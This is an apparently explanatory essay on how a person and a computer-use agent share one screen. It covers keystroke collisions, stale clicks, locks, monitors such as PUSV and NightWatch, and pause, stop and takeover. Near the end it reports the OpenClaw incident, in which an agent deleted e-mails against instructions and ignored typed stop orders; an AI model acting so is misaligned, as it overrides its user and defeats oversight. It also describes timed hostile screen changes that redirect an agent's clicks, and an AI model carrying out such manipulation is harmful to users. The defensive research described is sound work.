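*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) tested the obvious remedy, a better display, in a road study in Sweden. Sixteen people drove a car with two levels of automation. At the lower level, they had to supervise the car and keep both hands on the wheel. At the higher level, they could let go and do something else while a hidden driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Everyone drove with both an older display and a new one that the researchers had designed to make the driver's responsibilities clearer.

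Drivers kept making mistakes with both displays. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), a companion paper on the same drives, reports the counts. Drivers tried to switch on the higher level where it wasn't available 16 times with the older display and three times with the new one. But they took their hands off the wheel in the lower level four times with the older display and seven times with the new one. Three drivers, all using the new display, were unsure which mode they were in after the car asked them to take over. These counts are too small to show that either display was better. Novakazi and colleagues blame much of the remaining misuse on what the drivers already believed about the automation.

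Two of the three confused drivers had been using the lower level before they switched to the higher one. When the higher level ended, they expected the car to go back to the lower one, but it went to fully manual driving. A person could make the same kind of mistake with Claude. If Claude takes over the full screen for one step, the person may expect it to return to background windows afterwards, and so may start typing too early.

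Sound has a mixed record. The tone in the Tesla usually got drivers to hold the wheel again. *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020) observed 21 drivers on a public highway. Kim and colleagues report that drivers in that study failed to notice when they had accidentally turned the automation off, even though the car gave both a sound and a visual signal. The Tesla's tone came with an instruction to hold the wheel, whereas a sound for a mode change leaves the driver to work out what has changed and what to do. A sound is therefore a reasonable choice when an agent needs an approval, but it is less likely to help someone who has stopped the agent without knowing it.

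Kim and colleagues suggest that the car should explain why the automation switched off, particularly when a driver repeats the same error. Three of their drivers accidentally turned off the lower level of automation a total of six times by pressing a pedal, and couldn't work out what they were doing wrong. Explanations are easier to give on a computer than in a car because the person has time to read. After a stray keystroke, the message "Paused because you typed in the date field. Click Resume to continue" would show what had changed, why, and who has to act next, none of which a glowing tab can show.

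## What happens when the person and the agent act at once

If nothing on the screen warns them not to, the person may start typing or clicking while the agent is still working. The result depends mostly on how the harness delivers the agent's input and how old the agent's last screenshot is.

### Keystrokes mixed in one field

Suppose the agent is typing "late arrival" into the hotel's special requests box when the person clicks into the same box and types "quiet room". If all the keystrokes go through the desktop's ordinary keyboard stream, the browser receives one sequence of letters with nothing to show who typed which.

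On Windows, a harness can keep the person's keystrokes out of the agent's text by sending all of the agent's keystrokes in a single call. According to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, Windows won't mix the user's own keystrokes into that list. "Late arrival" then stays intact, although it may still land in the middle of "quiet room". If the harness sends each key in its own call, perhaps with short delays so that a slow page can keep up, the person's letters can fall between the agent's.

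When a person and a program type at the same time, their keystrokes can get mixed together. AutoHotkey's *Buffered hotstrings* gives a clear example, though with an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. AutoHotkey is a Windows tool that can expand abbreviations as a person types. In the example, the user types "hs", and the script deletes it and types "hotstring" with 40 milliseconds between keys. If the user carries on with "is good" without waiting, the result might be "hotistrinsg". One of the script's backspaces may also delete a letter the user has just typed. The script needs only about a third of a second to type the word. At the same pace, an agent would need 12 seconds to type a 300-character message to the hotel, which gives the person far more time to interfere.

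Keys that the person is holding down can change what the agent types, because SendInput doesn't reset the keyboard first. If the person is holding Shift, "12 May" could come out as "!@ MAY" on an American keyboard. Holding Ctrl is worse, because the "w" in "with breakfast" could become Ctrl+W, which closes the browser tab.

### Text that lands in the wrong window

If the person or the agent changes the input focus while the other is typing, whole words go to the wrong place. When the person changes it, the agent's text may go into a letter the person is writing. Anthropic advises stopping a batch of actions when one fails, but that doesn't help here because the typing itself succeeds.

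Most of the public bug reports describe the opposite case, in which the agent moves the focus away from the person. Several come from programming tools, where people type to an agent while it works:

- In *Cursor loses focus in chat input when in-editor browser is active*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, describes a chat box that stopped accepting text mid-sentence whenever the agent used the built-in browser. Cursor's staff replied that this was a known issue and blamed a conflict over focus between the browser and the chat.
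- An earlier Cursor report, *Inadvertent typing due to cursor bug*, describes the text cursor jumping from the chat to the place where the agent was typing, so that the user's message ended up in the code.
- Texas Instruments' *Loss of focus/context during project build from AI chat window* describes a similar bug in its programming software. When the agent starts a build, the focus moves to a results panel, and the user unintentionally types there.

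The same thing happens between separate programs. כהן, who develops a tool that lets agents use Safari, describes in *I had a focus guard. macOS Tahoe walked through it three times* how Safari jumps to the front while someone is typing in Slack, so three keystrokes land in the address bar.

A stray Enter can do harm, unlike three stray letters in an address bar. According to the second Cursor report, if the agent suggested a command just as the user pressed Enter to send a message, the editor ran the command. This is a mode error, but the mode changed when the user was already pressing Enter, so even someone watching closely could have made it.

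These reports show that such collisions happen, but not how often. Both Cursor reports are about 2025 versions, and the company may have fixed the bugs since. But the risk remains, and OpenAI tells Codex users to cancel the task if Codex starts interacting with the wrong window.

### A pointer moved during a drag

Hotel sites often have a slider for the maximum price. To set it, the agent has to press the mouse button on the slider's handle, move the pointer and release the button. If the agent is using the person's pointer and the person nudges the mouse just before the agent releases the button, the limit can end up at €210 instead of €150, and the list of hotels will include rooms the person can't afford.

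Claude can request a drag as a single action or as a separate press, move and release. Anthropic specifies that the separate press and release happen at the pointer's current position. If Claude is dragging a slider and asks for a screenshot before releasing the button, the button stays down while the model reasons, and any mouse movement during that time moves the slider.

The person's input can interrupt even a quick drag by the agent. Many apps need a short delay between the steps of a drag, and Microsoft's *When you synthesize input with SendInput, you are also synthesizing the timestamp* explains that three events half a second apart require three separate calls. Windows keeps the user's input from landing between events in the same call, but it can still land between calls.

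Users of older automation tools have run into this. A support question about Sikuli, a program that automates the screen, is titled *Mouse interrupt action after mouse was moved externally by user*. Similar reports about AI agents are hard to find, perhaps because agents drag less often than they click, or because people who see a misplaced slider assume that the agent put it there.

### A page that changes between the screenshot and the click

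The collisions described so far happen only when the person and the agent act within moments of each other. A stale action can occur even if the person finished typing several seconds before the agent clicks.

Let s₀ be the screen at time t₀, when the agent takes a screenshot, and s₁ the screen at time t₁, when the harness carries out the resulting action. The observation-to-action gap is d = t₁ − t₀. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines v(a, s) as 1 if action a is valid on screen s and 0 if it isn't. The action is stale when v(a, s₀) = 1 and v(a, s₁) = 0. An action that was wrong from the start, such as a click on 21 May because the model misread the calendar, is not stale, and a shorter gap would not have prevented it.

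Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, use a slightly different test. It is met when the page has changed and the action now picks out a different element or value, written as Bind(a, s₀) ≠ Bind(a, s₁). This can happen without an attack. In their example from the Forbes homepage, the agent decides to click on an article, an advertisement loads on top of it, and the click opens the advertisement.

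How an agent locates buttons and links affects whether it can handle some of these changes. Jiang and colleagues tried ten open-source agents on 14 test cases. Seven of the agents clicked at screen coordinates, and all seven went wrong when the layout shifted. The other three identified the button or link itself, so they still found it after it moved. But all ten failed when the layout stayed the same and a value changed, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy.

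A person's correction is usually of this harder kind. If the person is changing 12 May to 14 May when the agent clicks "Book", the button hasn't moved, so the click lands in the right place, and only the date is different.

### How long the gap lasts

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the gap between the harness capturing a screenshot and sending the click or keystroke to the operating system. In the April 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 worked through ten tasks from the original OSWorld benchmark on a virtual Linux computer, including managing files, running terminal commands and using a browser. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds and a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

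Ten tasks are a small sample, and the gap varied with the task and the model. On a simple checkout page, where Claude only had to click "Place Order", the gap averaged 4.06 seconds over 45 trials. In one trial with Qwen3.6-plus, a model from Alibaba, it reached 35.2 seconds.

The evidence doesn't show that newer models have closed the gap. In November 2026 Su and colleagues tested Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. They cite Xu's average gap and don't give one for their own agents, but their timings allow a rough estimate. With MiMo, an average OSWorld task took 666 seconds, of which 197 seconds, or 6.9 seconds per step, passed outside the model. This implies about 29 steps per task and 16 seconds of model time per step. The harness can't click until the model has finished, so the average gap must have been at least about 16 seconds. No average for the fastest models of late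 2026 seems to be public.

When an agent runs a batch of actions or a program, the later actions rely on older information about the page. If a program runs for a minute without checking the page and then clicks "Book", that click is based on information more than a minute old.

The screen often changes during the gap even when no person is involved. On OSWorld, Su and colleagues found that some part of the screen changed significantly before the harness acted in about 17% of steps with either model. Most of these changes had nothing to do with the action: when an action had a target, the area around it changed only about 1% of the time. On a set of live web pages, including dashboards, rotating images and games, this figure was 16% when the researchers switched off the part of their system that discards stale actions. In a shared session, the changes that matter are the ones relevant to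 the agent's action, and nearly all the changes a person makes while correcting the agent's form are of this kind.

### How likely the person is to change something

In a simple model, the person makes relevant changes at random, at an average rate r, and no change affects when the next one comes. If we divide the gap, of length d, into many short slices of length δ, each slice passes without a change with probability of about 1 − rδ. As the slices get shorter, the product of these probabilities approaches exp(−rd), which is the chance of no change during the whole gap. The chance of at least one change is therefore 1 − exp(−rd).

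In the hotel example, someone busy editing the form might make a relevant change every ten seconds, while someone mostly watching might make one a minute.

| Gap | One change every 10 seconds | One change a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.18 s (Xu's shortest) | 27% | 5% |
| 6.51 s (Xu's mean) | 48% | 10% |
| 13.23 s (Xu's longest) | 73% | 20% |
| 16 s (rough estimate for MiMo) | 80% | 23% |

The risk also grows over a task. With one change a minute and a gap of 6.51 seconds before each action, there is a 42% chance that a change occurs during the gap before at least one of five actions.

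Both rates are illustrative, and so is the assumption that changes are independent. Real edits come in bursts. A person who retypes a date makes several changes within a few seconds and then none for a while, so at the same average rate, more of the agent's actions would be unaffected.

A correction is also a reaction to what the agent has just done, which probably matters more. Say the agent enters 21 May by mistake and the harness immediately takes its next screenshot. The person notices after a second and fixes the date in three more. The correction falls inside a gap of 6.5 seconds, so the agent's next action will almost always rely on the old date. The formula's 48% is much too low for corrections like this, which are one of the main reasons people touch the screen.

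People also have a gap, though a much shorter one. If it is half a second and the agent changes something every ten seconds, the same formula gives 5%. Someone trying to click "Edit dates" could click just after the agent opens the payment page and hit whatever is there instead.

### Why the check and the click stay separate

The obvious remedy would be a single command that clicks "Book" only if the form still contains what the screenshot showed. Programmers call an operation atomic if nothing else can happen partway through it. Operating systems have long offered atomic file operations, which let a program check a file and use it without another program replacing it in between.

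Jiang and colleagues explain that browsers give an outside program no standard way to pause a page while the program clicks. The browser treats the agent as one more source of input, and the page keeps running its own scripts and timers and receiving data from the network. People have never needed a way to pause the page, and a page that kept freezing would be unpleasant to use.

The operating system also doesn't prevent changes between the agent's check and its click. Xu argues that it could do so only by freezing everything while the model reasons. In a shared session, this would also lock the person out of their computer for several seconds before every click.

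The input functions work at too low a level for a harness to attach a condition such as "only if the date is still 12 May". SendInput puts events into the same stream as the physical mouse and keyboard, and Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* explains that much higher layers of Windows handle them afterwards. Even checking the keyboard's state can return an outdated result. Microsoft's *When something gets added to a queue, it takes time* (2014) describes a customer whose program simulated pressing the A key, immediately checked whether the key was down, and sometimes got the answer "no". Windows had accepted the event but hadn't processed it yet.

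A harness can check the page again just before it acts. Sample code from OpenAI confirms that the button is still in the right place before clicking, because the page may have changed since the approval. But the check and the click are separate commands, and in the system that Jiang and colleagues built, about 0.13 seconds passed between them. With one relevant change every ten seconds, the chance of a change in that time is 1.3%, so a last-moment check can remove most of the risk but not all of it.

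Jiang and colleagues suggest two browser additions that would close the remaining gap. One would briefly freeze part of a page, and the other would let the agent submit a click together with a condition for the browser to test. The condition seems better suited to a shared session, because a freeze could block the field the person is trying to correct. But the condition would have to cover the date as well as the button, or the browser would allow the wrong booking.

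### Hostile changes and ordinary edits

Xu and Jiang and colleagues both wrote about security, mainly malicious software or websites that deliberately change the screen while an agent is reasoning. Only part of what they found applies to someone fixing a date.

The timing also applies when the person changes the page, because the gap is the same length whoever makes the change. The definition of a changed target also applies, and the agent still can't check the target and click it in one uninterrupted step.

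The success rates of Xu's attack don't carry over to a person sharing the screen with an agent. Xu's hostile program changed the screen exactly one second after the screenshot, in a spot chosen to catch the click, and some versions of it redirected Claude every time. A person doesn't know when the agent takes its screenshots and isn't trying to trick it. Most of the person's edits, such as adding a phone number while the agent is choosing a room, would leave the agent's next click harmless.

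An ordinary edit, such as a corrected date, shows on the screen, so it is easier in principle to detect than a hostile change, which can be invisible. But the edit may alter very few pixels, as when a "2" becomes a "4".

The biggest difference is that the agent should distrust a change made by an attacker but accept one made by the person. If the person changes the date to 14 May and the agent treats that as interference, it may put the old date back. A defence that only stops the click prevents a bad booking in both cases, but when the person made the change, it leaves the agent with the wrong idea of what they want.

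### When both do the same step

The person and the agent can also interfere with each other when they are trying to do the same thing. If both enter 12 May in the date field, one after the other, the second entry replaces the first and the date stays the same. With other controls, every click changes the result. If each clicks an unticked box for breakfast once, the box ends up unticked, and if each clicks the "+" beside the number of guests once, the form adds two guests instead of one.

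If the person and the agent both click a calendar's next-month arrow, the agent can then pick the wrong date because its screenshot is out of date. For example, the calendar shows April 2027 and both want May. The agent clicks the arrow, and the harness takes a screenshot of May. The person, who was already reaching for the arrow, then clicks it too, which moves the calendar to June. When the agent clicks where the screenshot showed 12 May, it selects 16 June.

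There are few public reports of a person and an agent duplicating a step. The closest documented case is a test by Jiang and colleagues in Google Sheets, where each of ten agents had to enter a value in a particular cell while other people could be editing the sheet. All ten failed because they entered content that conflicted with updates made in the meantime. Agents can therefore miss other people's edits in ordinary shared software, but the people in this test weren't trying to help the agent with its task.

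If the person and the agent both click "Book", the mistake can cost money. Some sites disable the button after the first click or recognise the second request as a repeat, but others make two reservations. The risk is greatest when the person takes over, books the room and then lets the agent continue from an old screenshot of the unfinished form.

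## Rules that decide whose input takes effect

When the person's input conflicts with the agent's, a harness can apply a fixed rule. It can block one party's input, make one party wait, combine the two inputs, or check just before each action that nothing important has changed. Products often use more than one of these rules at a time.

### Locking out other agents

A lock works like an "occupied" sign on a door. Before its first action, a program checks for a shared record marking the screen as in use. If there is none, the program creates one, does its work, and then deletes the record. If there is already a record, the program waits or gives up.

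Claude Code uses such a lock to limit the computer to one session at a time. According to Anthropic, a session takes the lock at its first action on the screen. Two Claude Code sessions therefore can't fill in the hotel form at once. The person can still type in the form while a session is using it, because the lock doesn't apply to the keyboard. Pressing Escape gives the person the screen back but doesn't release the lock, so other sessions stay locked out.

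If a session crashes, Claude Code releases the lock once it detects that the session's process is no longer running. It presumably wouldn't release the lock if the session were stuck but still running, so the person would have to close that session.

A program can also lose track of what it has locked. In *Chrome extension browser bridge can lose session ownership while tabs remain visible*, a Codex user describes a tab that stayed open and signed in. Codex could claim the tab, but connecting to it could fail with an error that the tab wasn't part of the session. This is one user's report, but it shows that a tab can look available to the person when the agent can't use it.

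Chrome applies the same idea to the person and the agent. Its published code for agent tasks (Chromium, 2025) requires that the agent and the user never be in control at the same time. This rule determines which of them Chrome counts as in control, but it doesn't by itself stop a stray keystroke from reaching the page.

### Blocking the person, or letting the person win

To keep the person's keystrokes off the page, the harness has to discard them before they reach the browser. But then someone who notices the wrong date, 21 May, in the date field can't correct it. Blocking input is easier to justify when it lasts only as long as one action. Blocking it for half a second would have kept the nudged mouse from affecting the price slider, and few people would have noticed.

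The opposite rule is that the person's input always takes priority. Whenever the person touches the keyboard or pointer, the harness drops the agent's pending action and sends no more of the agent's actions until the person gives control back. The harness can't take back a click that has already reached the hotel's server.

Codex combines the two rules when it works on a locked Mac. According to OpenAI, it first checks that the unlock request belongs to an active, trusted task, then blocks local use while the Mac is briefly unlocked. If it detects any local input, it relocks the Mac.

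The person's input therefore locks the screen, which ends the agent's control without giving the person any. Neither can reach the half-filled hotel form until the owner types a password. This would be very frustrating for someone correcting a date at their own desk.

### Waiting for a pause in typing

Claude has a gentler rule for background windows on a Mac. Anthropic says that it "generally waits if you're in the middle of typing." The natural way to build this is with a timer, where the harness records when the person last pressed a key and holds back the agent's actions until a set time has passed. Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude waits or when it makes exceptions.

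Any such timer treats a long enough pause as a sign that the person has finished, which may be wrong. Someone correcting the date may type "14", look up at a wall calendar for two seconds and then type "May". A one-second timer could let the agent click "Book" during that pause. A ten-second timer would prevent this, but someone who writes letters all afternoon could then keep the agent from doing anything.

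Waiting also makes the agent's information older. Suppose the agent chose its click from a screenshot taken 6.5 seconds ago, and the person then types for 20 seconds. If the harness releases the click when the typing stops, the click is based on a screenshot that is 26.5 seconds old. An agent that waits for the person can therefore be more dangerous than one that doesn't, unless the harness discards the old action and takes a new screenshot.

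### Adding the two inputs together

Airbus airliners accept input from both pilots at once. Each pilot has a sidestick, a small joystick that sends its own signals to the flight control computers. The two sticks are not mechanically linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing.

If both pilots of an Airbus A321 move their sticks, the computers add the two inputs and limit the sum to what one fully deflected stick could command. This rule is in the airline's manual, as reproduced in *Control issues during landing and go-around involving Airbus A321, VH-OYF, Sydney Airport* (2026), a report by ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. On a scale from −1 for fully forward to 1 for fully back, two pilots who each pull back by 0.4 produce a combined input of 0.8, twice what either pilot commanded. If one pulls back by 0.7 while the other pushes forward by 0.7, the sum is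 zero and the aircraft seems not to respond to either.

The pilots can't feel this happening, so two green lights come on and a recorded voice announces "DUAL INPUT". Either pilot can then hold down a button on their stick to switch off the other one, and the voice announces "PRIORITY LEFT" or "PRIORITY RIGHT".

In June 2025, a first officer was landing an A321 at Sydney when it drifted off the runway's centerline, and the captain ordered another attempt. The first officer began to climb. The captain, startled, moved the other sidestick too, and both pilots were flying the aircraft for six seconds. According to the ATSB, the captain realized this only on hearing the warning, then pressed the priority button and announced "I have control". The handover distracted the crew, so they retracted the first stage of the flaps out of sequence, but this did no harm.

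*Dual inputs*, a safety bulletin from the French accident investigator BEA, describes the same problem in aircraft with linked controls. On a Boeing 777, whose computers average the positions of the two control columns, both pilots made inputs for 53 seconds during an abandoned landing in 2022. In a more serious case in 2014, the captain of an ATR 72 took hold of the controls without saying so, and the co-pilot, unaware of this, pushed the other way. The aircraft exceeded its load limit, which badly damaged the tail and injured a cabin crew member.

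Aircraft such as the 777 generally have no dual-input warning. In 2022, one airline recorded 0.4 dual inputs per 1,000 flights on its 777 fleet and had 0.44 reported per 1,000 on its Airbus fleet. The airline counted them differently, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. BEA notes that pilots themselves reported far fewer of the 777 cases, and thinks the Airbus warning prompts crews to report. Conflicts may also go unreported in an agent product without such a warning, because a person who isn't told that the agent was typing too may blame the garbled text on their own clumsiness.

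Airbus sorts dual inputs, in which both pilots move their sidesticks at once, into accidental touches, brief adjustments and instinctive reactions to a surprise. It found that the instinctive inputs were larger and lasted longer. A harness might similarly ignore a mouse movement of a few pixels and give the person control when the mouse crosses the screen. Codex would then keep working if someone bumped the desk, but it would sometimes ignore an owner who moved the mouse hesitantly.

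### Why text merges and clicks don't

Adding two pilots' sidestick inputs works because each input is an amount. Half of a climb command is still a command to climb, and a pilot who dislikes the result can correct it a moment later. Pointer movements can be added in the same way, and two mice plugged into one computer will both move the same pointer.

Software can often merge text that a person and an agent enter at the same time. Suppose a shared document reads "late arrival". The person inserts "quiet room, " at the start while the agent adds " please" at the end. The agent chose its position when the text ended after character 12. The person's insertion is 12 characters long, so the editor moves the agent's insertion to position 24, and the document reads "quiet room, late arrival please". Programmers call this adjustment operational transformation, and it lets several people type in one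 Google document. The editor has to know who typed what and where, so this method doesn't work in an ordinary text box on a hotel's website, which receives only a stream of keys.

Merging also works on characters, not meaning, so it can combine two edits into text that neither the person nor the agent intended. If the text is "12 May" and the person changes the 2 to a 4 while the agent changes it to a 3, the editor can delete the 2 and keep both new digits, so everyone sees "143 May".

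There may be no way to adjust two clicks so that both take effect. Suppose the person clicks "Cancel" as the agent clicks "Book". If "Book" goes first, the hotel takes the reservation and the person's click may come too late. If "Cancel" goes first, the form closes and the agent's click lands on whatever is behind it. Averaging the two positions, as the 777 does with its control columns, would put the click in the blank space between the buttons. Some clicks are compatible, such as ticking "breakfast" and ticking "parking". When they aren't, the harness has to drop one, and it is usually safer to drop the one that spends money.

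### Checking the screen just before acting

A harness can also let both parties work freely and look again before each of the agent's actions. Xu built such a check, called PUSV (Pre-execution UI State Verification). Just before a click, it takes a new screenshot and compares it with the one the agent used. It cancels the click if any of three tests fails:

- The square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target must look nearly the same, with a score of at least 0.92 on a standard measure of image similarity.
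- No more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere may have changed noticeably.
- No new window may have appeared with a word such as "security" or "alert" in its title.

PUSV stopped all 180 clicks in trials where a script had put up a notification or raised a hidden window over the target, taking less than 0.1 seconds each time. It stopped only one of 45 clicks on a web page where the script had added a transparent layer that changed no pixels, and it stopped that one only because of the browser's own animation.

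Xu also reports no false alarms, but from only 30 harmless trials. A check that wrongly canceled one harmless click in ten would still have about a 4% chance of raising no false alarms in 30 trials.

Su and colleagues later tested PUSV on DynaCU-Bench, a harder set of tasks on web pages that keep changing. The agent, using Xiaomi's MiMo model, solved 39.5% of 49 tasks without PUSV and 33.3% with it. The drop was largest on live dashboards and brief notifications, because comparing pixels doesn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that matters. In their desktop tests, each check took 1.4 seconds, far longer than in Xu's setup.

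Their own system, NightWatch, tries to judge what a change means. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters watches the screen at ten frames a second and answers fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the agent's target is still there. Simple thresholds turn the answers into three interventions:

- While the agent is reasoning, a new dialog, error or page makes NightWatch interrupt it and start the step again from the current screen.
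- When the agent has chosen an action, NightWatch voids it if the target has gone, changed or disappeared behind something else.
- After an action, NightWatch wakes the agent as soon as the page seems to have settled, instead of after a fixed delay.

The last of these has the same problem as the typing timer, because a page can stop moving briefly while it loads. Su and colleagues trained the model on recordings that showed whether the screen moved again during the next second. Someone could presumably train a model on typing pauses in the same way.

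On 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, the MiMo agent succeeded 68.0% of the time with NightWatch and 66.3% without it, which is no real difference. The time spent outside the model's reasoning fell by a third, from 197 to 133 seconds per task. Almost all of this reduction came from waking the agent sooner. NightWatch interrupted the agent about once every two tasks and voided about three actions per hundred tasks, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of either.

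On DynaCU-Bench, which is more informative, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with MiMo but stayed at 34.7% with the smaller Qwen model. The gain is about two tasks in 49, and I wouldn't rely on it, because the ordinary fixed delay scored 33.3% when Su and colleagues rebuilt it inside their own controller.

 The evidence for voiding is firmer. With that intervention switched off, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

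Neither Xu nor Su and colleagues describe a test with a person working on the same screen. Scripts made all the changes in Xu's tests, and the benchmark tasks supplied those in Su and colleagues' tests. Only one of the 49 DynaCU tasks involves collaborative editing, and the MiMo agent solved it every time, with or without NightWatch.

The designs of PUSV and NightWatch suggest that both would miss the correction in the hotel example. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, PUSV's 0.2% threshold is about 4,100 pixels, while changing "12 May" to "14 May" alters perhaps a hundred, so the click goes through if the date is more than 80 pixels from the "Book" button. Yet PUSV cancels the click if the person scrolls a letter in another visible window. NightWatch checks whether the screen shows a different page "rather than the same page with small updates", and a new date would count as a small update.

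Jiang and colleagues' monitor tracks the page's underlying structure instead of its pixels. It records changes to elements, text and layout while the agent reasons. If it has recorded any, it cancels the agent's action and alerts the user. It prevented every failure in their 14 test cases, each run ten times, and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Only warning the model about page changes had no measurable effect. The monitor also cancels actions after harmless changes, such as a new advertisement. It may miss a person's typing, because browsers store what is entered in an ordinary field separately from the page's text, and this kind of monitor detects it only if the page changes in response.

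Checking only the relevant form fields would serve the person better than comparing pixels. Before clicking "Book", the harness could read the date, price and number of guests from the form and compare them with the values the agent expects. This would detect a corrected date but ignore a changed advertisement. General-purpose systems probably compare pixels because someone would otherwise have to decide which fields matter for each kind of action.

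### The cost of starting over

After each canceled action, the agent must take a new screenshot and reason again, and the person may change something else in the meantime. If relevant changes occur at random at rate r, and the gap between screenshot and action has length d, the probability that no change interrupts an attempt is exp(−rd). The agent therefore needs exp(rd) attempts on average.

The time lost depends on when the harness detects the change. If it checks only at the end, every attempt takes the full d seconds, so the expected total is d × exp(rd). If it interrupts the agent at once, each failed attempt ends when a change arrives. The expected number of changes before success is exp(rd) − 1, and because changes arrive at rate r, the expected time is (exp(rd) − 1)/r. The table uses Xu's average gap of 6.51 seconds.

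| Relevant changes | Expected attempts | Time, checking at the end | Time, interrupting at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One a minute | 1.1 | 7.3 s | 6.9 s |
| One every 10 seconds | 1.9 | 12.5 s | 9.2 s |
| One every 3 seconds | 8.8 | 57 s | 23 s |

Starting over wastes little work when the person is mostly watching, but it becomes impractical when they are busy in the same form. A slower model needs many more attempts. If the person makes a change every three seconds, a gap of 16 seconds (the rough estimate for MiMo) would mean about 207 attempts for a single click.

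In practice, the agent would usually be able to act when a burst of edits ends. That is a good reason to combine restarting with waiting, so that the agent doesn't start while the person is typing in the form.

NightWatch allows at most two interruptions and two voided actions per step, so a page that keeps changing can't delay the agent forever, but the agent may eventually act on an outdated screen. In the random model with one change every three seconds, the agent would use up even four restarts 62% of the time. Restarting also doesn't make the agent respond faster. On 21 of the 49 DynaCU tasks, the MiMo agent failed in every run with and without NightWatch, often because the page changed faster than the model could respond.

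### A formal rule for switching control

Research on shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine operate something together, such as a robot, offers a more principled way to decide who should act. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) describes a method that gives control to one party at a time and factors in the effort of switching when deciding which party should have it.

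Suppose the agent has control. Let D be the expected extra cost of leaving it there instead of giving control to the person. Let h be the person's cost of switching, including the attention it takes, and a the agent's. Let p be the probability that the person actually takes control when the agent hasn't offered it. Measured against having the person in control already, there are three options worth comparing:

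- If nobody does anything, the cost is D.
- If the person tries to override the agent, the cost is h + (1 − p)D.
- If the agent offers control and the person accepts, the cost is h + a.

The team should choose the option with the smallest loss. Overriding is better than doing nothing when D is greater than h/p, and better than a joint handover when D is less than a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if p is at least h/(h + a).

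In the paper's example, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so the threshold for p is 0.6. With an attentive person, for whom p is 0.7, the agent should carry on while D is below about 0.43. Between 0.43 and 0.67 the person should override it, and above that the agent should offer control. With a distracted person, for whom p is 0.3, relying on an override is never the best choice. The agent should carry on while D is below 0.5 and offer control when D is above 0.5.

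Control goes back to the agent only if both agree, so the agent can't take it from the person.

Banik and Hovakimyan tried the rule in a simulation of a drone descending to a set height. Its average penalty was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated person always had control and 45.6 when the machine always did. A simpler rule, which called in the person whenever the drone was too far from its target, did worst at 55.3. It left out both the penalty for switching and the chance that the person wouldn't respond.

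The assumptions are very different from the conditions of a hotel booking. The drone's motion follows linear equations, and every cost, including that of switching, grows with the square of the drone's distance from the target. A booking form has no such distance, and one click on "Book" can do all the damage at once. The costs are known in advance, the "person" is a second controller, and the values of p are set beforehand. Both controllers also have exactly the same goal, whereas people often step in because the agent lacks information about what they want. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), an earlier paper, extends the mathematics to partly different goals, but someone still has to specify those goals.

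The role of p may carry over better than the numbers. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating it by counting how often a person steps in when the machine has control and hasn't asked for help. A harness could keep a similar count. If someone hasn't touched the keyboard during the last 50 actions, the agent may be doing well or the person may have stepped away. Either way, the harness shouldn't rely on them to catch a wrong date, and the agent should ask before it clicks "Book".

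## How pause, stop and takeover work

The rules described so far apply automatically, usually to one click or keystroke at a time. Someone who sees that the agent is about to make the wrong booking will want to halt the agent altogether. They can pause it, which halts it until it resumes the same task, or stop it, which ends its current task or turn. In a takeover, the person gets input control partway through the task and can correct the booking themselves. Product labels don't follow these definitions closely, so a "Stop" button in one product can end much less than a "Stop" button in another.

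### From the key press to the hotel's server

Suppose the agent has filled in the hotel form with the wrong date, 21 May, and is about to click "Book". The person's most dependable way to halt it is a key or button, because the harness can react without involving the model. Claude Code's Escape key works like this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that developers build agents' shutdown controls outside the reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them.

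A typed "stop" is weaker because the model has to read it and obey. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began emptying the inbox anyway. Yue twice ordered it to stop, in different words, then ran to the computer to kill the processes, according to Tom's Hardware. The setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune.

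Typed messages are better suited to changing a task than to halting it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave web agents an incomplete or mistaken request, then sent the missing part or a correction about 60% of the way through the task. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of 165 tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the message. Other models did worse, and newer ones would probably do better. The researchers didn't run the same tasks with the full request given at the start, so it is unclear how many failures the late message caused. They also delivered the message between actions, so they didn't test the hardest part of a halt, which is interrupting an action in progress.

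When a halt reaches the harness, the model is often still working on its reply, and the harness can cancel that request. It can also discard a click the model has already chosen, as NightWatch does when the target changes. In one test by Su and colleagues, an agent playing a color-matching game had to click the cyan swatch. The agent took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and the swatches moved in the meantime, so NightWatch discarded the click. A harness could also discard the click if a person pressed Escape during those 5.8 seconds.

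Canceling the request isn't always enough, because part of the old reply may already be on its way. If a person stops the agent and tells it to book 14 May instead, the harness might still carry out a click on "Book" from the old reply when it arrives late. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each run of an agent a version and lets only the current version publish output. When the researchers replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated output got through.

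When the model sends a batch of actions, the harness has to check for a halt before each one, as with confirmations. Otherwise it will run the whole batch, including the click on "Book". A program written by the model is harder to halt because it can keep running without another reply from the model, so the harness has to end the program.

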